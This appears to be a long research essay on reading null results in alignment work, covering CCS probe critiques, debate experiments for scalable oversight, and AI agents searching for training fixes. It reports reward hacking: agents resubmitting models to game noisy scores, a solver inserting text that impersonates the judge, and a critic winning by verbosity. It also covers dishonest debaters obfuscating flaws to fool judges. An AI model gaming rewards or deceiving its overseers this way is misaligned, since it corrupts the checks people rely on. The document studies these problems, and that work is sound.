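The check that takes the most work is for another team to write the program from scratch. This exposes details that the original researchers never thought worth mentioning. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study of more than 250,000 training runs, describes an earlier finding about PPO, an algorithm that had replaced TRPO. Most of PPO's improvement over TRPO came from small additions in its code rather than from the change to the algorithm that was supposed to explain it. A second team that built PPO from its central idea alone might have concluded that the idea did not work.

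When two teams get similar results independently, those results are much less likely to come from a bug. While Melis and colleagues were tuning their LSTMs, another group was working separately with a different design and different training algorithms. That group's paper, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), reported a perplexity of 57.3 on the same text, close to the 58.3 that Melis and colleagues reached.

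CCS did poorly on autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang looked into the causes and, replicating an earlier result, improved its performance. At least some of the poor performance therefore came from how people had been running CCS. The improvement does not answer the separate objection that CCS finds things other than knowledge.

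### An experiment that stayed inconclusive

The Google DeepMind researchers who criticised CCS never found out why their experiment with political statements failed to show CCS picking up an imitated person's beliefs. The team listed five possible explanations. The table gives their rough likelihoods and adds a way to test each one.

| Explanation | The team's view | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
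| The hypothesis was wrong | 5–10% for most of them, 25% for one | See whether the failure survives the other four tests |
| The model was too weak | Moderately likely | Repeat the experiment with a stronger model |
| The code had a bug | Moderately likely | Run the same code on texts where CCS did find a character's view |
| CCS found no stable pattern in the activations | Likely | Train from many seeds and compare the probes |
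| The probes did not carry over to the statements used to interpret them | Definitely happened, and may have been the cause | Score the probes on new statements of the same kind as the training data |

These explanations can all be true at once. The fourth describes the result more than its cause, since either a bug or a weak model could produce it. The fifth is different because the team had observed it, so they were not inventing a fault to protect their hypothesis. But they had not shown that it was enough to explain the failure.

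Staying 90 to 95% confident after the failure was at least mathematically consistent. Suppose a researcher started at 96%, thought the experiment had a 50% chance of failing even if the hypothesis was right, and was sure it would fail if the hypothesis was wrong. After the failure, her confidence should be 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.04), or about 92%. A colleague who started at 86% and had the same opinion of the experiment would end up at about 75%.

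Most of the disagreement could therefore come from how confident each of them was beforehand. The team had some grounds for confidence, because CCS had picked up the answers of the character Alice in another experiment. But those prompts described Alice and her habit of giving wrong answers, whereas the political statements only hinted at who might be speaking. Ninety per cent seems fair for the claim that CCS can pick up somebody else's view, but too high when the text merely implies that view, so the colleague at 75% was probably closer. More importantly, the team did not run CCS on the Alice texts, which would have been an easy way to look for the bug.

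### Trying one idea in many versions

Researchers usually have time to try only a few versions of an idea, but AI agents can now try far more. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw its score and tried again. The agents tested between 44 and 221 methods per behaviour.

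Many of these proposals were versions of the same idea. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The search therefore comes close to an experiment on how much the details of an idea matter.

The choice of method mattered a lot. Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking and had an AI auditor try to provoke the bad behaviour, which an AI judge then rated from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the top one 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the untrained model scored 8.7, the bottom method 7.8, the middle one 2.5 and the top one 2.1. Chen and colleagues had already excluded methods that failed to improve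 every benchmark or that damaged the model's general abilities, so the full spread was wider. Somebody who had tried only the bottom method for deception could have concluded that this kind of training makes models more deceptive.

A score of zero after one attempt was weak evidence against an idea. Twenty-eight human researchers in the study proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and Chen and colleagues implemented each idea once, without letting its author revise it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, but the agents found methods that did both on all seven. For deception, the best human idea and the best automated one had the same core mechanism.

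A failure after 150 attempts should count for more than a failure after one, but not 150 times more. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each version has a 5% chance of working, and if it isn't, every version fails. The middle column of the table treats the attempts as independent. The last column adds a 30% chance that a shared fault, such as a model that is too small, would make every version fail even if the approach is sound.

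| Versions tried, all failing | Chance the approach is sound, no shared fault | With a 30% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 37% | 42% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 23% |

If the versions might share a fault, the probability never falls below 23%, however long the search goes on. To learn more, the researchers have to change what the versions have in common. The agents' attempts all used the same small models, benchmarks and half-hour limit, and the same AI proposed them. An agent may also drop an idea after a few bad scores, before the idea gets its 150 attempts.

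A long search also makes success less convincing. The best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score. In another run, the agents could see only one benchmark for prompt injection, and their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, it closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%.

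One experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to a fair test of a method that failed even after a long search. They restricted the agents working on sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but let them construct the examples freely. The agents tried more methods in this run than in any other in the comparison, but the best one closed only 4.5% of the gap. When the agents could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a teacher version of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4%. The model, benchmarks and training time were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the restricted run did so much worse. This is good evidence against plain supervised fine-tuning for this task, but it comes from one run per condition on one model with 2 billion parameters, and a larger model or longer training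 might give a different result.

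## Checking whether the test was too weak: the debate experiments

Even when the code is right, a null result may mean only that the test was too weak. Researchers often suggest this explanation but seldom test it. Debate is an exception, because since 2022 several teams have changed the features of the early experiments that looked too weak and tried again.

### Two null results with the story in view

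Parrish and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The single-turn experiment tested judges under three conditions: with only the story, with the story and short extracts that the argument writers had picked as evidence, and with the story, the extracts and an argument for each answer. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and extracts, and adding the arguments did not help.

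The extracts acted as a positive control by showing that the experiment could detect something useful. This suggests that judges could be helped even with only 90 seconds to spend on a story. The exact time limit also seems unlikely to explain the result, since judges typically answered in about a minute, and pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy. A quarter of the judges said afterwards that they mistrusted the arguments, but those who reported reading them were not significantly more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

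For the two-turn experiment, which added counter-arguments, Parrish and colleagues kept the best 16 of 32 judges. With a mild incentive to abstain, judges who had read both rounds were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without any arguments. With a stronger incentive to abstain, they were right 64.7% of the time with the arguments and 66.7% without. None of these differences was statistically significant. Two people rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing is not an obvious explanation for the lack of a clear benefit.

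In their abstract, Parrish and colleagues write that their findings suggest "debate is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions. In the conclusion, they limit this claim to multiple-choice questions in this kind of set-up. The narrower claim has held up better, because the next experiment used the same collection of questions and got a different result.

### Hiding the story from the judge

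Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and colleagues reported that experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed about 3.5% of the story. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

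Michael and colleagues also changed the comparison, from judges who saw no arguments to consultancy, in which the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04, so a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if debate made no difference). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could easily be chance.

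Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why the earlier studies might have failed:

- The debates had a fixed length, so a debater could make a claim in the last turn without having to defend it.
- The judges could not ask questions.
- The judges could skim the story, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments.

These are all plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed them together, so their result does not show which one mattered. They also changed the comparison. Parrish and colleagues had asked whether arguments help somebody who can look at the story, while Michael and colleagues asked whether a second expert helps somebody who would otherwise depend on one possibly dishonest expert. A second expert could help in that situation even if arguments don't help somebody who can look at the story.

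One early reader called the paper a de facto negative result. Only one comparison among the four settings showed a significant difference, and only narrowly. The reader asked whether that result had been corrected for multiple tests. One of the paper's authors replied that it had not, but that human debate against human consultancy was their main comparison and the one where they had expected a difference. Each debate also took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. The author is right to reject the label, since a ten-point gain in the predicted direction is not a negative result. But the reader was right that the evidence was thin, because with so few sessions the true gain could have been anywhere from about zero to about 20 points.

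The null result with GPT-4 is easier to explain because Michael and colleagues measured how well it debated. It quoted the story less than half as much as the human debaters did. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates, and judges rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent. Such measurements serve as a manipulation check, which shows whether the step a method relies on actually took place. Debate relies on each side exposing the other's mistakes, and GPT-4 rarely did that well.

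GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants. Judges were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer. If debate failed to beat consultancy because the AI debaters were too weak, it should succeed with better ones.

### Trying again with stronger AI debaters

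Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on QuALITY, again with the story hidden. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues had found the same ten-point gap with human debaters.

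Khan and colleagues' result is good evidence that the AI debaters of 2023 were too weak, although they also changed the prompts and the format. They then ran a tournament between debaters of different strengths. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

With AI judges the gap was larger, 76% against 54%, but it overstates debate's advantage. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always believes a consultant who is wrong half the time will score 50%, regardless of how well debate works. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy, and trained debaters by having a model argue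 against itself. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved, and debate was the only protocol for which this trend was significant.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) moved beyond reading comprehension to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. They also compared debate with a more demanding baseline, in which the judge answered the question alone. Debate beat this baseline when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it had little or no advantage when nothing was hidden from the judge. It also did not beat giving the judge the text.

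These results help to choose between the three explanations for the 2022 failures. Kenton and colleagues found that changing the number of turns had little effect, and Elasky and colleagues later found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions. That leaves the hidden story as the best-supported explanation, though both studies used AI judges, while Parrish and colleagues used people.

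| Experiment | Could the judge see the text? | Right with debate | Right with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, for five minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (no arguments) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | No | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |
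| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | No | 76% | 54% (consultancy) |

If hiding the text from judges is what matters, debaters may be helping mainly by quoting it, as Elasky and colleagues warned. But quoting cannot fully explain the results of the human debates, because consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, and the consultants' judges still did worse.

### Why debate helped three pairs of models and not two

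Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. It saw a programming problem or logic puzzle and a stronger model's proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, the judge also heard from a critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

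| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
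| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Two things separated the successes from the failures. In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said.

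*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each. One program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and total for the sizes of its branches, and to recognise impossible requests. With three nodes the smallest possible total is 5, but the program allowed 3. On its own, the judge reran the sample cases and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through the three-node case and rejected the program.

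In the other example, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge had the information it needed to confirm this, but its table of checks included a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

Model size alone does not explain the two failures. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B have almost the same number of parameters, but debate helped with only one of them. The same gpt-oss judge checked answers in 82% of consultancies and 31% of debates. A developer who looked at the transcripts might try training or prompting the judge to check objections before waiting for a bigger model.

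General ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate their two conditions from broader capability. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment does not show whether one would have been enough. Pairing the gpt-oss judge with a much better critic could test this. If the judge still ignored correct objections, the critic's ability would not have been the main problem.

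The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, mainly because consultancy did better. Suitable tasks were also hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists several datasets that the team abandoned because the answer keys were often wrong or the models already got nearly everything right. In mathematics, models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic that exposed a bad step could lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

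A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the experiment was not really adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the answer. The team accepted the objection. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding an independent critic than about the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

### Measuring the trend across model strength

Researchers can often test the claim that a model was too weak without waiting for a better one. They can run the same experiment on several existing models and see whether the method's advantage is larger for stronger models. A null result from one model is equally consistent with the model being too weak and with the method not working, but a trend across models can distinguish between these explanations.

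Suppose a team thinks these two explanations are equally likely, and then finds no advantage in any of four models of very different strengths. The chance of this result might be 10% if weak models are the cause and 80% if the method does not work. The probability that weak models are the cause then falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%.

Debate needs separate tests of debater strength and judge strength. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters generally made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction on a wider range of tasks. Supporters of debate predicted this when GPT-4 failed in 2023, so these results support the approach, but they do not guarantee that judges can keep up indefinitely. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others in which success rates in debate and three other oversight games all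 fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

The trend across judges is less clear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
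|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, by far the smallest of these models, did much worse after the debate, which fits the idea that a judge can be too weak to benefit. But most of the larger models already knew the answers, so debate couldn't help them much. A flat trend among judges who start at 90% accuracy would be very weak evidence about debate.

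Carro and colleagues tried to leave more room for improvement by instructing the models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. This lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by almost 10 points, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 1.5. These figures are hard to interpret because a model may stick to a false belief only because it was instructed to hold it. A better test would use questions that the judges get wrong without such instructions.

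The result for people is more encouraging because about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, and Michael and colleagues had not tested people with strong prior opinions. Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The people who saw debates did improve, but this may be partly because they happened to start ten points lower. The gap between the two groups afterwards was about nine points.

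### Training the debaters

Except for those by Arnesen and colleagues, the experiments so far mostly used models with no special training in debate, whereas Irving and colleagues had wanted to train the debaters against each other. Training could make debate work better by teaching debaters to find each other's mistakes, but it could also make debate work worse by teaching them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

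In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. A weaker, fixed model judged the solutions. In the comparison condition, the model in training earned reward by convincing this judge that its answer was correct. In debate, it also played a critic, which earned reward by convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

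Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy started to fall. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The steady accuracy matters more than the small gain in the peak, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

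In preliminary runs, the critic learned to sway the judge by writing at great length, and it soon won almost every game. A less patient team could easily have reported a failure at this point. Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they think models trained to debate will probably exploit the judge by default. The limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The early runs therefore revealed a real weakness of the method, but they did not show that training with debate cannot work.

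The same experiments show how a test can hide the value of one part of a method. With the normal judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference. The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the reply helped, and accuracy came close to what the normal judge had reached without a reply. When Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, their judges may have been too good to need them, although those experiments involved no training.

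Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a null result that might be due to a weak test. To avoid the cost of training, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no significant further gain. This could mean that critics do not need training. Arcadia Alignment suggested instead that the solver had not been under enough pressure to exploit the judge, and warned that the estimates were noisy. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. This supports the weak-test explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because their untrained critic was a different model.

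Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent work by Wells and others, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the model in that experiment had largely mastered its mathematics problems before training began, whereas their own model still had a lot to learn. This might explain the different results, but that is a guess until somebody repeats the Wells experiment on harder problems.

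### A problem that stronger models may not solve

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a different problem in 2020, when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. As Michael and colleagues summarise it, a dishonest debater could make a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, though neither could confidently say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument.

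The problem comes from the debate's rules rather than from weak models, because the rules require the honest debater to locate the error. A more capable honest debater can find more flaws, but a more capable dishonest one can hide them better, so there is no particular reason to expect the problem to shrink as both improve.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. This is only mildly reassuring, because a few quotations from a short story could usually settle the questions being debated. Elasky and colleagues say the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol, so their gains do not show that debate can overcome such arguments.

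Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 by changing the rules. In their prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The estimator no longer has to find the faulty claim. The prover can then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

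Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and neither side knows which one is wrong. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99%, which makes the whole argument about 37% likely to be right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A dishonest prover who does not know where the flaw is has no good way to choose which estimate to challenge, but an honest prover who can defend the individual steps can show that the estimates are too low.

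Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the honest side can win without needing much more computation than its opponent. One assumption is that the final answer does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps, and some long arguments will not meet it. The proof also describes debaters who play the game well, and whether training produces such debaters is an empirical question. An experiment could vary the length of the arguments and the strength of the models. If judges do worse on longer arguments and stronger debaters do not narrow the gap, the problem is more likely to be in the protocol than in the models.

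## Finding whether the flaw lies in the idea: contrast-consistent search

The problem of obfuscated arguments comes from debate's rules, so stronger models may not solve it. CCS has a similar kind of flaw in its loss, and its critics proved it. It was harder to tell how much of the approach shared that flaw, but several later methods now help answer that.

### How CCS works

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both texts through the language model and records the activations at the last word. CCS assumes that these activations reflect the fact that one text is true and the other is false.

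The two texts also differ more obviously in their last word, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A probe that detected only this word could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, for a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations before training, subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from that of each "Yes" text and doing the same for the "No" texts. So they knew from the start that at least one feature besides truth satisfied the loss, and they removed it by hand.

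The probe takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which has a consistency term and a confidence term. Both terms are necessary because a probe could reach zero loss on the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for every input, and on the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for every input.

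To answer a question, CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3, the average is 0.75, so the answer is yes. However, the loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so no probe's reported accuracy could be below 50%.

The published average accuracy for CCS was 71.2%, ranging from 61.7% for GPT-J to 82.1% for UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues had two further reasons to think that CCS was finding something like truth. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the tasks, some of which were quite different. And when the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The second result is weaker evidence, because Burns and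 colleagues also found that the models behaved much the same when the earlier answers were correct. The unusual format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the false answers did.

### Why any yes-no feature can reach zero loss

The proof by Farquhar and colleagues that any yes-no property can have a perfect CCS loss is short. Call the property h, with a value of 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability h and the "No" text the probability 1 − h. Its loss is

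[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = [h − h]² + 0 = 0

The min term is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's final answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), both of which equal h, so it answers every question according to the chosen property.

Suppose the questions are whether cats are mammals and whether Paris is in France, and the chosen property is being about an animal.

| Text | Truth probe | Animal probe |
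|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? No | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |

The animal probe classifies the claim that Paris is in France as false, but its answers are perfectly consistent and confident. Reversing them would correct the answer about Paris but make the answer about cats wrong. Two questions allow four sets of answers with zero loss, and 20 questions allow more than a million.

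Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a more general result. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability p for those questions with 1 − p reverses the answers without changing the loss. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1.

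These results remove the main theoretical reason for expecting CCS to find knowledge, which was that few other features would satisfy its loss. They don't show whether linear probes can express those other features, or whether training would find one of them before it found truth. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that nobody had given a theoretical reason to expect truth to come first, and then ran experiments.

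### What training finds

With ordinary film-review prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, classified the reviews well. When Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, for all three methods.

Two good controls make this failure less ambiguous than most. The results on ordinary prompts showed that the code worked. A probe trained with the correct answers still did well on the altered prompts, so the model was strong enough and its activations contained the right answer, but CCS found something else in them.

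Because real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied, then inserted a randomly chosen opinion of hers into each prompt. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive, and did so more reliably than they had detected "Banana". A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

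The experiment shows that CCS can miss the truth, but it is weaker evidence that CCS finds other people's beliefs, such as Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may have learned only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

The prompt also affected CCS's accuracy without an added distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CCS was more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, whether or not it said a professor had received them.

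*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that the prompt changes how easily CCS finds the truth. It reports a similar comparison with Mistral-7B and a different set of tricky claims. CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor, but a probe trained on the correct answers scored 81% with all three. The truth was equally available each time, which is evidence against a possible defence of CCS, that the instructions made the model think harder about the truth and so left more for the probe to find.

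On Chinchilla, k-means often had a higher average accuracy than CCS and always varied less between runs. PCA and CCS also gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods with their accuracies would. In the original paper, a version using PCA had already scored 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. All three methods use contrast pairs, which probably accounted for most of their accuracy.

Laurito and colleagues explain why CCS and PCA behave so similarly. Let X and Y be the strength of some feature in the two texts of a contrast pair, after normalisation. PCA looks for the direction in which the difference between the texts varies most, which means making this quantity as large as possible:

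average of (X − Y)² = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The squares are large when the feature is strong, which corresponds to confidence. The last part adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A feature with strengths 3 and −3 contributes 36, while one with strengths 1 and −1 contributes only 4, even though both are perfectly consistent. If truth is the weaker feature, PCA will find the stronger one instead, and CCS is similarly biased toward stronger features.

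### The dispute over "Banana"

Sam Marks, who later commented on the SAE results, did not see how CCS could have learned to detect "Banana". The researchers had added the word to both texts in a pair, so a probe that detected it would classify both as true. Its loss would be at least 1 per question, at least four times the loss from assigning 0.5 to every text. Training to minimize the CCS loss should therefore avoid such a probe.

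Rohin Shah, a critic of CCS, replied that the probe had learned a combination of two features. It classified a text as true if it contained "Banana" and the label "positive", or "Shed" and the label "negative". Such a probe has a low loss because it gives the two texts in each pair opposite answers, but its final answer to each question depends only on whether the added word was "Banana".

A weighted sum of two separate features cannot produce that pattern, which raised another difficulty. Shah answered that the model had already computed the combination and stored it in a separate direction, where a linear probe could read it. Normalisation removes the direction for the label but not the one for the combination.

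Marks thought it would be shocking if language models did this for features in general, and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong. He found that Shah was right, and reported the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical term for such a combination). This partly closes the gap in the proof. Linear probes can represent at least some of the unwanted features, because the model already computes the combinations.

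The truth of a text in a contrast pair is a combination of the same kind. "Are cats mammals? No" is false because its last word doesn't match the correct answer. CCS can work only if the model stores this combination, so Shah saw no obvious way to remove the "Banana" combination by further normalisation without also removing truth.

### From the method to the approach

In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues described CCS as one member of a family of methods. Each method involves choosing a knowledge-like property, formalising it, and searching for features that have it. In CCS, the property is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The loss formalises this property, and the search is done by training a linear probe on activations.

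This split is useful because replacing one part does not fix the others. The proof is about the formalisation, so a stricter loss could avoid it. The experiments with "Banana" and Alice are about the search, which found the most prominent feature even when it used PCA or k-means. Any successor that looks for the strongest pattern without guidance could have the same problem.

The main reason for doubting the whole approach was that consistency is not unique to a model's own knowledge. A language model has to predict text by people with many different beliefs, so it would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people think, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. A stricter test of consistency would rule out features like "Banana", but might still find somebody else's beliefs instead of the model's own knowledge.

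Burns had suggested that only a few features would satisfy the consistency requirement, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expected there to be many, and doubted that anyone could recognise the right one even on a short list. They admitted they had no solid empirical evidence for this, and their experiment on political stances, which might have provided some, was inconclusive.

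They were more than 95% confident in their verdict on CCS because they had a proof and several clear experiments against it. They were only 70% confident about the wider approach because their evidence against the other methods consisted of similar results from PCA and k-means and an argument about how models represent beliefs.

They also said what would make them substantially more optimistic about the approach:

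- evidence from inside a model that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of people it simulates;
- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has found.

Higher accuracy would not show that a method had found a model's own knowledge, because a method that finds what well-informed people believe could also score well on questions that people can answer. One commenter doubted that the models in these experiments had any knowledge of their own to find, since they had learned only to imitate human text. If the commenter is right, the problem would lie in applying the research goal to such models, and a model trained further to be an assistant might be a better test.

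### Repairing the search

Laurito and colleagues found a way to do what Shah had doubted was possible. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. This largely cancels their differences, including which one is true, but keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering program then groups similar pairs, and the researchers normalise each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the unwanted combination depends only on the label, so subtracting the group's averages removes it. The difference between true and false remains because which text is true varies from one question to the next.

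The table gives their results for Mistral-7B.

| Test | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Tricky claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |

Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions affected CCS less than the critics had reported. Only a few CCS probes for Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion, although more did for other models. They could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice avoids the answer "company", and got high accuracy on three models with ordinary CCS. CCS evidently fails in these ways more often on some models than on others.

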